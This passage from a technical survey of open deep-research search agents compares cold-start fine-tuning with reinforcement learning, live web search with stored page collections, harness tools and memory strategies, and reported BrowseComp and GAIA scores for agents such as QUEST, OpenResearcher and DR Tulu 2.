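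Some earlier agents had also skipped the cold start. R1-Searcher, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 20.4 percent on GAIA with Qwen-2.5-7B. It answered two more questions correctly than the untrained model and 11 fewer than WebDancer at the same size. R1-Searcher was trained on easier questions than WebDancer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of skipping the cold start. *TAPO* (2026) also skipped it, training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to search with text and images on about 3,900 questions. It too kept searches short, with at most ten rounds.

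DR Tulu 2 is the strongest counterexample to the usual order of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training the first DR Tulu model in that order, starting from Qwen3-8B. A year later, Chen and colleagues trained DR Tulu 2 from Qwen3.5-4B using only reinforcement learning, with no examples from a teacher. It scores 44.6 percent on BrowseComp, slightly above the 43.4 percent of Tongyi DeepResearch, which has more than seven times as many parameters and went through mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Over ten tests, DR Tulu 2 averages 49.3, against 39.6 for the best earlier open agent.

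A cold start is therefore not essential for every model, perhaps because newer base models already have the skills it used to teach. Qwen-2.5-32B may have needed to learn to call tools and keep a search going over many steps, while Qwen3.5-4B may have learned both before Chen and colleagues began. Base models have certainly improved. In *T-Search* (2026), which describes an agent for hard searches over stored documents, the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averages 41.5 across seven tests. Search-R1-32B, an earlier agent that learned to search through reinforcement learning, averages 14.1, though with its own tools and harness.

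This remains a hypothesis, because none of these comparisons trains an old and a new base model both with and without a cold start. DR Tulu 2 also differs from WebSailor in ways that could matter as much. Its training questions were different, and it trained on stored pages, which made searches far cheaper and removed the limit that a paid search service places on the number of attempts. If direct reinforcement learning mainly needs more attempts, cheap searches could replace a cold start even with an older model.

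Other groups still use a cold start with recent models. The T-Search researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a teacher's trajectories before reinforcement learning, and the final agent averaged 56.0 in a single run. *RubricSearch* fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on 7,479 demonstrations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 2,161 tasks.

DR Tulu 2 and QUEST-4B come closest to a direct comparison, since both start from the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. DR Tulu 2 had only reinforcement learning and QUEST-4B only fine-tuning. QUEST-4B is among the earlier agents in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so its average is at most 39.6, nearly ten points below DR Tulu 2's. However, the two also trained on different tasks, and these results do not show whether DR Tulu 2 would have done better still with a fine-tuning cold start.

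## Training on the live web or on stored pages

The search engine an agent trains with limits how much practice a research group can afford. Live search sends every query to the real web through a paid service. Local search covers only a fixed collection of pages that the group keeps on its own machines. Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST trained with live search, while OpenResearcher and DR Tulu 2 trained with local search.

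| | Live search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $0.50 to $5 per 1,000 searches | No fee per search, but the group must build, store and run the collection |
| Speed | About 1.5 seconds per search and 8 seconds per page | About 0.15 seconds per search and 0.17 seconds per page |
| Repeatability | Results change over time, and some calls fail | The same query always returns the same pages |
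| Realism | The agent practises on the web it will later use | Depends on which pages the collection holds |

The fees add up because reinforcement learning repeats so many searches. Ai2 estimates that one training run can generate about 10 million queries, and it paid around $5,000 in search fees per run for the first DR Tulu. Paid services also cap requests per second. At 300 requests per second, the limit in Ai2's projections, 10 million queries take more than nine hours, and adding processors doesn't shorten that time.

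The speeds in the table come from *LiteResearcher*, in which Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter agent on about 32 million stored pages. Their local search was about ten times faster than an online engine, and their page store about 46 times faster than Jina, the service that fetches pages for WebSailor. To keep the index small, they represent each page by a single vector, a list of numbers computed from its title and a summary. The engine compares the query with these vectors, so it may miss a page whose useful detail is in neither the title nor the summary. Over the whole run the agent made 73.2 million tool calls, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 online.

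Repeatability matters because reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question. If a live search engine returns the right page to one attempt and an error to another, the update rewards the model for luck. A fixed collection also lets researchers see where a search went wrong, provided they know which pages hold the evidence. In OpenResearcher, Li and colleagues did this with their teacher model on BrowseComp-Plus. The teacher answered correctly in 62 percent of attempts where a supporting page appeared in the search results, 87 percent of those where it opened such a page, and 8 percent of the 303 where it opened none.

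The main risk of local search is that it makes research look easier than it is. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent that searches for videos, argues that a simulator returns cleaner results than the web, so the agent learns to trust the top result without checking it and never learns to recover from a failed search. To prevent this, its simulator degrades the results at random. For each search, it retrieves a large pool of candidates and draws a new "retrieval condition" that determines what the agent sees, so the quality of the results varies from one search to the next.

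A stored collection can also lack the pages an agent needs. Many earlier agents trained on a snapshot of Wikipedia, and *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports that the agent could not retrieve the evidence for 3,321 of 9,000 training questions from the usual snapshot. On 866 of the 9,000, the model sometimes remembered the answer without finding it, so it probably learned mostly from lucky guesses. Filling the gaps in the collection changed the results more than switching training algorithms did.

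### QUEST's cache

Xie and colleagues combined the two approaches in QUEST. Their agent searches the live web during training, but the harness caches the results of searches and page visits and reuses them when the agent repeats a request.

Caching works well for reinforcement learning because the model attempts each question many times and often starts in the same way. If 16 attempts at the bridge question all begin by searching for "Harlow Point lighthouse engineer", the group pays for one search instead of 16. Every attempt also gets the same ten results, which makes comparing them fairer.

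Caching saves less as the attempts diverge, because a simple cache treats a reworded query as new even when it asks for the same thing. Page visits should repeat more often than searches, since a page has the same address however the agent reached it. The first request for any search or page still costs money and can fail. *DR Tulu* describes a cache shared across the whole system and controls that keep requests within the services' rate limits, yet the search fees still came to thousands of dollars per run.

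### OpenResearcher's collection

Li and colleagues used local search to generate demonstrations for fine-tuning, not for reinforcement learning. They used the web once, to build the collection, and then produced every trajectory offline.

1. They sampled 10 percent of the questions in MiroVerse, an existing set that requires long searches, which gave them about 6,000 questions with known answers.
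2. For each question, they sent Google a query made of the question and its answer together. After cleaning the results and removing duplicates, they had about 10,000 answer-bearing pages, which they call gold documents.
3. They mixed these with 15 million pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The FineWeb pages serve as distractors.
4. They converted every document into a vector with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an Alibaba model, so that the engine could find pages with a meaning close to the query's.
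5. The teacher made its 16 attempts at each question without seeing the answer. About 97,000 trajectories survived the checks on format and length, and some used more than 100 tool calls.

The method works because the query at step 2 includes the answer, since the question alone might not find the right page. Including the answer also favours pages that mention it together with the question's clues, so the stored evidence may be less scattered than it would be on the real web. The distractors are random web pages, mostly unrelated to any given question, so the misleading pages in BrowseComp-Plus should be harder to reject.

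Li and colleagues estimate that their 5.76 million searches would have cost $5,760 through Serper, which resells Google results, or $28,800 through a more expensive service. They put the cost of using their own search engine at $0.

That zero covers only fees, not the processors that turned 15 million documents into vectors, the machines that stored the index and answered the queries, or the staff time for setup. It also leaves out the searches in step 2, although 6,000 of them would cost about $6 at Serper's price. Running the teacher model is a large expense, but a group using live search would pay it too.

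The live figure is also uncertain. The 97,000 trajectories contain about 3.3 million searches, an average of 33.6 each, so the other 2.5 million may come from attempts that the checks removed. But the estimate leaves out the cost of page visits. The trajectories contain about 1.6 million of them, and a live agent would need a service to fetch the pages. Local search was probably still much cheaper, particularly for a group that reuses the collection, but the paper does not give the actual difference in cost.

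### Removing the answer-bearing pages

To test whether the one-time web search was necessary, Li and colleagues removed the 10,000 gold documents, had the teacher attempt the same questions again four times each, and fine-tuned a student on the new trajectories.

| Measure | With gold documents | Without gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the teacher found gold documents | 29.54% | 1.73% |
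| Teacher's accuracy | 56.86% | 43.81% |
| Student's score on BrowseComp-Plus | 54.81 | 6.35 |

The teacher lost only 13 points, so it could often answer from memory or from something in the FineWeb pages. After fine-tuning on these trajectories, the student's score dropped well below the untrained base model's 20.8.

A likely explanation is that the student learned to search without using what it found. When the searches in a trajectory return nothing useful, the teacher can still answer correctly if it already knows the answer. A smaller model that copies this pattern will stop searching and guess, though it knows much less than the teacher. This fits the earlier finding that failed attempts taught as well as correct ones, because those attempts used the full collection, where a good search could succeed. A demonstration's usefulness seems to depend more on whether the evidence was there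 to find than on whether the teacher reached the right answer.

Part of the drop may come from a difference in the amount of training data. The score of 54.81 is identical to that of the main OpenResearcher model, which was trained on about 55,000 correct trajectories, so Li and colleagues may have reused that result. Four attempts at each of 6,000 questions with 43.81 percent accuracy would yield only about 10,500 correct trajectories. A model trained on a fifth of the data would probably score lower, but that alone would hardly push it below the untrained model.

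### DR-Anything

OpenResearcher starts from existing questions and adds the pages needed to answer them. DR-Anything, the method behind DR Tulu 2, creates the questions and the collection of pages together. Chen and colleagues modeled it on work on coding agents, where programs automatically turn existing software projects into practice tasks.

1. The researchers supply a collection of documents and some seeds, such as names, facts or documents that users have clicked on. As few as 100 seeds are enough.
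2. A research agent starts from each seed and explores the collection, gathering information that the model in training will not see.
3. The agent uses this information to write a question and a verifier, the criteria for grading an answer.
4. The framework predicts the searches that a solver is likely to make, runs them once on the real web, and adds the resulting pages to the local collection.

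In the invented bridge question, the seed might be the Harlow Point lighthouse. The exploring agent would follow the trail from the lighthouse's engineer to the bridge and write the question, with 1932 as the answer. The predicted searches would include "Harlow Point lighthouse engineer" and "River Selm road bridge opened", but a solver might also try "Harlow Point bridge". That search could return pages about a different bridge, which the model would have to learn to reject. Unlike most of OpenResearcher's distractors, these pages would be close to the subject.

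Others had used parts of this approach. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026), about an agent that works with images and text, had a GPT model write several likely queries, fetched the pages for them in advance and added Wikipedia. Qu and colleagues fetched pages related to each question, then deleted the page the question came from so that the agent had to find the answer another way.

With any of these methods, the solver may make a search that nobody predicted. The local engine can then return only stored pages, even if the real web has a good one. Chen and colleagues tested whether their predictions helped by training agents on the same questions with different collections of pages. Agents trained with the predicted pages did better than agents trained on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

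The framework was used to build three training environments, for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature. Training a model on the general web, then science, then finance kept raising its average score, and its scores also rose on tests outside the subject it was being trained on.

In their comparison, search fees were $17.52 with the simulated environments and $4,548 with the live web. At the first DR Tulu's rate of about $0.50 per 1,000 queries, those sums would buy about 35,000 and nine million searches. Like OpenResearcher's figure of zero, the $17.52 covers only search fees, not the cost of running the model that explores the documents and writes the questions. A group that trains on the same environment many times can spread that cost across those runs.

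Simulated search may matter more for the time it saves than for the money. Each attempt spent an average of 0.8 seconds waiting for search results in simulation, compared with 186 seconds on the live web. Ai2 could therefore train on much longer attempts, with up to 150 tool calls and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Earlier open agents trained with windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some had as few as ten tool calls per attempt.

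### Why a weaker search engine helped

Chen and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of local search engine. Surprisingly, the agents trained with the weaker one searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web.

The stronger engine was a dense retriever. Like OpenResearcher's, it compares vectors, so it can match a query to a page that uses different words. The local index that Chen and colleagues adopted uses BM25, an older method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. For a search such as "who built the lighthouse", BM25 may miss a page that says "Marrow designed the beacon", while a dense retriever could well find it. An agent using BM25 then has to reword the query and try again. An agent with a strong engine may find the page immediately and get little practice at recovering from a poor search.

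*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found a similar effect by replacing the search engine with a language model that invents the results. The researchers had this model leave important details out of its snippets, so the agent had to open the pages. Over training, the agent went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4.0. An agent trained with a live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real snippets often contained the answer. The agent trained on simulated results also scored slightly better on WideSearch, with 50.3 against 45.6 on the measure that counts individual facts.

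These results do not contradict OpenResearcher's experiment. A weak search engine makes evidence harder to find, but a better query can still uncover it. If the page is missing, no query will work, however long the agent keeps searching. A useful training environment probably needs evidence that is present but takes effort to find.

### Moving to the live web

An agent trained on stored pages usually has to work on the live web afterwards. Robots trained in a simulator often do worse in a real room, a loss that robotics researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Chen and colleagues report no such gap after training the same model either in simulation or with live search and testing both versions on the live web.

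| Version | Accuracy on the live web |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% |
| Trained with live search | 35.4% |
| Trained in simulation | 38.2% |

Training in simulation added an average of 10.7 points across the three environments, compared with 7.9 for training with live search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier agents trained on ready-made local collections often did worse than those trained with live search. Two other papers make the same comparison directly.

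| Work | Agent and test | Trained locally, compared with live |
|---|---|---|
| *SearchGym* | ASearcher, GAIA | 12.6 points lower |
| *SearchGym* | ASearcher, xbench-DeepSearch | 11 points higher |
| *ProMMSearchAgent* | Its own agent, average of five tests | 1.9 points lower |

*SearchGym* (2026) compares two versions of ASearcher, an earlier open agent. On GAIA, the version trained on stored pages scored 26.2 percent and the version trained on the live web scored 38.8 percent, a difference of 13 questions out of 103. On xbench-DeepSearch, the version trained on stored pages scored higher, with 43 percent against 32. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the two versions learned different skills, or that results vary a lot between runs. In either case, a researcher could have supported either training method by reporting only one benchmark.

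*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) is a cleaner comparison because its two versions differed only in their search tool. One searched a local copy of Wikipedia and the other searched Google through Serper. After one pass through the training questions, the live version scored 1.88 points higher, but the local version trained 13 times faster, in 457 seconds instead of 6,018. Using the time saved for more training might well make up the difference in score, but the researchers did not test this.

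Differences between the page collections seem to explain much of the disagreement. The local versions of ASearcher and ProMMSearchAgent trained on Wikipedia, which lacks many of the pages that GAIA questions require. DR-Anything's collection includes pages that real searches returned. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, because agents trained on a fixed collection did worse than agents trained with the predicted pages, even with identical questions.

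Their claim still rests on one group's test of its own method with a four-billion-parameter model. The questions also came from the collections that the simulation serves, which may favour the simulated version. For example, a commercial search engine might be poor at finding a particular financial filing, so the agent trained with live search would fail more often and learn less. Another group could check this by training both versions on questions from an independent source.

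OpenResearcher's scores suggest that skills learned on stored pages carry over at least partly to the live web. Its student model gained 34 points over the base model on BrowseComp-Plus, which used the same kind of index and the same embedding model as the training collection. On the live web, it gained 15.7 points on BrowseComp, 13.6 on GAIA and 10 on xbench-DeepSearch. These tests ask different questions from BrowseComp-Plus, so the smaller gains cannot be attributed to the change of search engine alone. Li and colleagues also did not train a version on live search for comparison.

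Some groups still prefer to pay for live search. *Iris*, from September 2026, describes agents of 35 and 397 billion parameters that trained on the live web, and reports the best overall results among open search agents of their sizes. Its developers reduced their dependence on outside services by running the judge model and the page summariser on their own machines. To keep a few very long attempts from holding up each training step, the system interrupts unfinished attempts once enough others have finished, then resumes them in the next step from where they stopped. This requires starting about twice as many attempts as each step needs.

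## Running the trained agent: tools, step limits and memory

A trained model needs a harness to answer research questions. The harness determines which tools the model has, how many steps it may take and how much of its earlier work it can still see. Each of these choices can change the model's score as much as a round of training.

The QUEST group, Xie and colleagues, tried to reproduce the BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam scores that Alibaba's Qwen team had published for QUEST's base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They copied the Qwen team's way of managing context and used its official format for tool calls, but their scores were consistently lower. They suspect undisclosed differences in the prompts, the tool descriptions or the handling of websites that block automated visitors.

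The open agents run under quite different conditions.

| Agent | Tools | Limit on steps |
|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | Search, visit | 30 tool calls |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Search, visit, Google Scholar, Python, file parser | 128 tool calls |
| OpenResearcher | Search, open, find | 200 turns in tests |
| QUEST | Search, visit, Google Scholar, Python | 100 turns in training, more than 200 in some later runs |

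The limits are not directly comparable, because one WebSailor search call can contain several queries and an OpenResearcher call contains only one. A WebSailor agent that sends three queries per call could make 90 searches within its 30 calls.

### What each tool adds

OpenResearcher provides the clearest test of tools. Li and colleagues ran its teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus three times, changing only the tools between runs.

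| Tools | Accuracy | Average tool calls | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 43.86% | 70.6 | 80,512 |
| Search and open | 56.39% | 53.6 | 58,094 |
| Search, open and find | 62.17% | 50.0 | 52,249 |

With the two extra tools, the same model answered 152 more questions correctly, a gain of 18 points. That is more than half of the 34 points that fine-tuning added to OpenResearcher's student model on the same test.

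The agent also did less work when it had more tools. With search alone, it saw only short extracts, so it had to keep rewording its queries to find better ones. By the researchers' count, it reached a document containing the evidence on 1.45 percent of questions, against 51.2 percent when it could also open pages. It still answered 44 percent correctly with search alone, so many of those answers must have come from the extracts or the model's memory.

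With find, an agent reading a long county register in the bridge example could jump straight to "River Selm" instead of scrolling through the whole document. The teacher used find only about three times per attempt when it generated OpenResearcher's training data, so find added nearly six points here with few calls.

This test covers only one model, which OpenAI designed with tool use in mind, and one collection of stored pages. An agent fine-tuned on a particular set of tools may perform worse when those tools change. QUEST's larger model lost points on BrowseComp-Plus because it kept calling tools that the benchmark does not offer.

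### How many steps are enough

Li and colleagues also varied the number of turns allowed on BrowseComp-Plus, keeping the model, prompt and documents the same. Accuracy rose steadily with the limit and began to level off at roughly 100 turns.

WebSailor's limit of 30 tool calls looks low. In OpenResearcher's training data, the median successful attempt took 24 calls, so a limit of 30 would have cut off a sizeable minority of the successes. WebSailor's hardest training questions took OpenAI's o3 up to 40 calls. The limit probably lowers scores only slightly on GAIA, where most questions need only a few steps, and more on BrowseComp.

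Raising the limit mostly lengthens attempts that will fail anyway. The median failed attempt in OpenResearcher's data took 79 calls. Failed attempts were longer mainly because they used more searches, about 49 each against 22 for successful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that hard questions need better searching more than extra steps. Since failed attempts come mostly from hard questions, these figures cannot show whether a particular attempt would have succeeded with more steps.

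Memory limits may also contribute to the levelling-off at 100 turns, because an agent whose context window is nearly full gains little from being allowed another 50 steps.

### When the context window fills

If each cycle of the loop adds 300 tokens of thought and tool call and 900 tokens of results, a 32,000-token window fills after about 26 cycles and a 128,000-token window after about 106. Running out of context caused many of WebSailor's failures. Li and colleagues, who developed WebSailor, also noticed that performance can decline as an attempt gets longer, even before the context runs out.

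The simplest remedy is for the harness to end the attempt or ask the agent to answer from what it has found. An attempt with no answer counts as wrong. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier open agents mostly avoided the problem by limiting the number of turns or relying on a large context window.

A second remedy is to discard old material. The harness can keep only the most recent turns, but it then loses any early finding, even one the answer depends on. It can also delete everything, as discussed below.

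The third is to summarise. In QUEST, the harness watches the length of the history and, when it passes a threshold (16,000 tokens during training), sends the whole history to GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini condenses it into a structured record, and the agent continues in a fresh window that starts with this record. The record lists the searches made and the pages visited, and sorts what the agent has learned into three groups:

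- Trusted claims have direct support from a page the agent visited.
- Untrusted claims are ones that other sources contradict, with the reason.
- Uncertain claims have partial or conflicting support, and each comes with a next step, such as a page to visit or a query to run.

If the window filled after step 3 of the bridge example, the record might look like this.

| Group | Claim | Source | Reason or next step |
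|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Edith Marrow designed the road bridge over the River Selm. | Local history society's page | The page states it directly. |
| Uncertain | The bridge opened in 1932. | Search snippet | Another snippet gives 1931. Visit the county archive's page. |

After the visit to the archive, the next summary would move the 1932 date to the trusted group and list 1931 as untrusted, because the archive dates the first traffic to March 1932.

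This saves the agent from repeating work, but it also makes mistakes harder to undo. QUEST's prompt tells the agent to use trusted claims directly and to search for them again only if they are insufficient. If GPT-5-mini files a wrong date as trusted, the prompt therefore discourages the agent from checking it. The summary instructions also forbid deleting entries, except for duplicates and claims that move between groups, so the record keeps growing.

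Tongyi DeepResearch has a mode that summarises at every step. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* calls the summary an evolving report, S_t. In the notation of the first section,

S_t, τ_{t+1}, a_{t+1} ~ π( · | S_{t−1}, a_t, o_t).

At each step, the model receives the question, its previous report, its last action and the result of that action. It then writes a new report, its next thought and its next action. The input stays short however long the search lasts, and the agent needs no second model to manage its memory. But the raw result of each search is available for only one step, so the model has to search again to recover anything it left out of its report.

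### Starting again from nothing

QUEST's best BrowseComp score comes from a strategy called discard-all, in which the agent forgets everything. QUEST-35B scored 64.6 percent with discard-all and 45.5 percent with the record, using the same weights, a difference of about 240 correct answers out of 1,266. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 69.5 percent with discard-all and 61.0 percent with the record. Xie and colleagues still prefer the record because an agent that forgets everything must find the same facts twice.

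Under discard-all, the harness clears the history when the window fills, without summarizing it. The agent starts again from the question, not knowing what it has already searched for or read. After a reset at step 3 of the bridge example, it would have to look up the lighthouse's engineer again. Xie and colleagues used this strategy to compare fairly with proprietary agents, because Anthropic and other developers had tested their models the same way.

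Discard-all probably helps because each reset amounts to a new attempt. Suppose that in one window an agent finds the right answer 30 percent of the time, gives a wrong answer 20 percent of the time, and otherwise runs out of room. With no reset it scores 30 percent. If it can start again whenever it runs out, half of all attempts go on to a second window and a quarter to a third, so its score after three windows is

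30 + 15 + 7.5 = 52.5 percent.

The gain depends on the agent withholding its answer until it has a good one. BrowseComp suits this strategy because its answers are hard to find but easy to check. A reset also lets the agent drop a poor line of search, which a summary might carry forward.

The two scores do not show how much of the gain comes from the clean start and how much from extra searching. A fairer test would give both versions the same total number of tool calls. Discard-all may also work badly on other kinds of task. A BrowseComp answer is a single fact, so the agent loses little when its other findings are deleted, but on WideSearch a reset would delete facts it had collected for the answer. Xie and colleagues' main comparison gives discard-all scores only for BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus.

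A reader who sets QUEST's 64.6 beside another agent's score from a single window is therefore partly comparing two harnesses.

### Heavy Mode

Tongyi DeepResearch's Heavy Mode also makes several attempts at a question, but runs them in parallel and combines the results.

1. The harness starts n copies of the agent on the same question. Each one searches independently, using the evolving report as its memory.
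2. Each copy finishes with a final report and an answer.
3. A synthesis model reads all n reports and answers, and writes one final answer.

The short reports make the third step possible, because the full trajectories of just two or three agents could overflow the synthesis model's context window, according to *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*.

The table compares Heavy Mode with the ordinary agent's average over three runs. The ordinary agent's Pass@3 is roughly the score a perfect judge could get by picking the best of three answers.

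| Test | Ordinary mode | Heavy Mode | Ordinary mode, Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 46.7 | 58.1 | 63.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 38.3 | 45.9 |

On BrowseComp, Heavy Mode gains 15 points and comes close to Pass@3, although the synthesis model is not given the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam it gains only five of a possible 13 points. The difference makes sense if the synthesis model is better at identifying a well-supported answer to a search question than a correct answer to an expert-level academic one. The comparison with Pass@3 is rough, because the best possible score would be higher with more than three agents.

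Heavy Mode uses about n times as much computation as an ordinary run, plus the synthesis. It requires no further training, so its extra points come from the added computation, not from any change in the weights.

### The model that reads the pages

Most of these agents use a page summariser instead of reading web pages directly. WebDancer and WebSailor use Qwen-2.5-72B for this, even for the WebSailor agents with only three and seven billion parameters. The summariser is 24 times the size of WebSailor-3B.

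The summariser does much of the skilled work of research. QUEST prompts its summariser to find the relevant sections of a page, copy out the evidence at length, write a summary and judge how much the page contributes to the goal. If the summariser reported that builders finished the River Selm bridge in 1931 but left out when traffic first crossed it, even an excellent agent would probably give the wrong year.

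| Agent | Model that decides | Model that reads pages | Model that condenses memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-3B | 3 billion parameters | Qwen-2.5-72B, open-weight | None |
| QUEST-35B | 35 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini, closed | GPT-5-mini, closed |
| OpenResearcher | 30 billion parameters | The agent itself | None |

In such cases, "small" describes only the model that chooses the next step. Measuring that model is still useful, and some comparisons remain valid. Li and colleagues point out that WebSailor-7B beats WebDancer-32B on BrowseComp, and the summariser can't explain the difference because both agents use the same one. But someone with a modest computer who wants to run WebSailor-3B as it was tested also has to run a 72-billion-parameter model or pay for access to one.

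Calling QUEST "open" raises the same problem. Its weights, data and training scripts are public, but its standard set-up sends every page it visits to a company's server, along with its history whenever that grows too long. Xie and colleagues suggest that the smaller QUEST models could run locally where privacy matters, such as in biomedical research or legal analysis. But they tested the two-, four- and nine-billion-parameter models under the same settings as the larger one, so OpenAI's GPT-5-mini presumably read the pages in those tests too. A hospital using that set-up would send its questions and notes to OpenAI.

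Depending on a closed model also makes results hard to repeat. When Xie and colleagues asked people to compare QUEST's reports with those of proprietary systems, they had to use the systems' current versions, because older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were no longer available through those products. The same could happen to GPT-5-mini, and then nobody could run QUEST exactly as published.

Replacing GPT-5-mini should be possible. During reinforcement learning, the group switched to DeepSeek V3.2 for both jobs when it hit the request limit, which happened about 3 percent of the time. QUEST also practised both jobs in mid-training, so it could try doing them itself. Its score in that setup would be the fairest measure of QUEST as a self-contained open agent.

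OpenResearcher comes closer to that standard because its score includes the agent's own reading mistakes. But on the live web, it still depends on a paid search service.

### What goes wrong during a run

Wu and colleagues report that WebDancer, when given a math problem, may call a tool named "calculate", which does not exist. The agent also sometimes keeps acting after it has confirmed the answer.

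Even a run that Li and colleagues present as an example of efficiency contains needless calls. OpenResearcher had to name the writer Merriam-Webster quoted in its Word of the Day for June 27, 2022. It found the page with its first search and displayed all of it with its second call, then opened the same page twice more before correctly answering "Annie Levin". The repetition did no harm in a run of five calls, but in a run of 100 calls, repeated pages would use up the context window.

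Other runs stall. On a BrowseComp question about a bicentennial battle monument, OpenResearcher wrote for 71 turns that it intended to search but made no tool call. It searched once at turn 72, found nothing useful, and went on in the same way until its budget ran out at turn 100, without giving an answer. This looks like the repetition that spoiled many attempts in WebDancer's fine-tuning tests. A harness could catch such a loop by intervening after a few turns with no tool call.

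Poor use of the available tools is harder to catch. On a question about a musician with more than 25 albums, OpenResearcher made 64 searches but never used its open tool to read a page. It answered "Tyler, The Creator" with 55 percent confidence and invented a 35th album to fit the clues. The right answer was Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, a Ghanaian highlife artist.

An agent can also open a page containing the correct answer and still get the question wrong. The answer to another question was an artist whose song was on the shortlist for a US presidential candidate's campaign song. At turn 12, OpenResearcher opened a news report listing songs that Hillary Clinton's campaign had suggested, including one by KT Tunstall, the correct answer. It then found that Céline Dion had won the contest and treated winning as the same thing as being on the shortlist. Over 77 more turns it tried to make the other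 clues fit Dion, noted that one did not, and answered "Céline Dion" with 92 percent confidence.

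## What the agents are reported to score

The table lists leading open agents by release date, with the scores their developers report on BrowseComp and GAIA. Each score is the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly.

| Date | Agent | Base model | Parameters (billions) | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | WebDancer-QwQ | QwQ-32B | 32 | 3.8 | 51.5 |
| July 2025 | WebSailor-72B | Qwen-2.5-72B | 72 | 12.0 | 55.4 |
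| Autumn 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 30 | 43.4 | 70.9 |
| November 2025 | MiroThinker-v1.0-72B | A Qwen model | 72 | 47.1 | – |
| March 2026 | OpenResearcher | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B-Base | 30 | 26.3 | 64.1 |
| May 2026 | QUEST-35B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 45.5 | 80.8 |
| September 2026 | AREX-2 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 84.0 | – |
| December 2026 | DR-Tulu2-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 44.6 | 78.7 |

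The MiroThinker score is an average of three runs and comes from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a table of results from November 2025. The AREX-2 score comes from Steel.dev, a company that sells browser tools for AI agents and keeps a list of published BrowseComp results. Both sources cover only BrowseComp, so dashes mark the two models' other scores. The GAIA score for DR-Tulu2-4B comes from Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026), a Japanese summary of Ai2's documentation. Wu and colleagues tested WebDancer only on GAIA and WebWalkerQA, so its BrowseComp score comes from Alibaba's later work on WebSailor.

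BrowseComp scores rose from 3.8 percent for WebDancer (about 48 of the 1,266 questions) to 84.0 percent for AREX-2 sixteen months later (more than 1,060). GAIA scores started higher and rose less, from 53 of the 103 questions for WebDancer to about 83 for QUEST-35B.

Model size and release date don't explain the ranking well. Tongyi DeepResearch scored more than three times as high on BrowseComp as WebSailor-72B with less than half as many parameters. OpenResearcher came out months after Tongyi DeepResearch but scored well below it, probably in part because it was trained without reinforcement learning. QUEST-35B would rank second at 64.6 if the table used its result with the discard-all strategy.

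MiroMind's MiroThinker agents are no longer all open, and the company describes the best one, MiroThinker-H1, as proprietary. H1 combines MiroThinker-1.7, a model of about 235 billion parameters, with steps that check the agent's work. Steel.dev lists H1 at 88.2 percent on BrowseComp.

### What training added

The base models could already answer some of these questions. The WebDancer results for the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, let readers separate the contributions of the model, the tools and the training.

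| Version | GAIA score | Questions correct, of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B without tools | 6.8 | 7 |
| The same model in a ReAct loop with tools | 18.4 | 19 |
| The same model after WebDancer's training | 31.0 | 32 |

The tools added 12 correct answers and the training added 13. Without tools, the model correctly answered two of the 52 Level 2 questions and none of the Level 3 questions.

Other groups also report the base model's score in the same set-up as the finished agent's, which is the fairest way to measure the effect of training.

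| Agent | Test | Base model | Trained agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer-QwQ | GAIA | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 |
| OpenResearcher | BrowseComp | 10.6 | 26.3 | 15.7 |
| OpenResearcher | BrowseComp-Plus | 20.8 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | Average of ten tests | 30.8 | 49.3 | 18.5 |

The gains on the live web are large and fairly similar, at 14 to 19 points, but a group can gain nearly as much by starting from a better base model. The two versions of QUEST give a rough measure of this effect because they use the same recipe with different base models.

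| Test | QUEST-30B (Qwen3) | QUEST-35B (Qwen3.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 37.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |
| GAIA | 69.0 | 80.8 | 11.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 48.2 | 61.0 | 12.8 |

On GAIA, the newer base model added about 12 correct answers, nearly as many as all of WebDancer's training added to QwQ-32B. On BrowseComp, QUEST-35B scores two points higher than Tongyi DeepResearch, but QUEST-30B, which starts from the same generation of Qwen as Tongyi DeepResearch, scores six points lower. QUEST-35B's lead therefore comes from its base model, and Alibaba's recipe for Tongyi DeepResearch did better on this test.

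The gain from training also depends on how well the base model performs in the harness. Ai2 published scores for Qwen3-8B, the base model of the first DR Tulu, both in a plain retrieval set-up, which gives the model documents to answer from, and in DR Tulu's own search harness.

| Test | Base model, plain retrieval | Base model, DR Tulu's harness | Trained DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.6 | 70.5 | 75.9 |
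| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | 18.9 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
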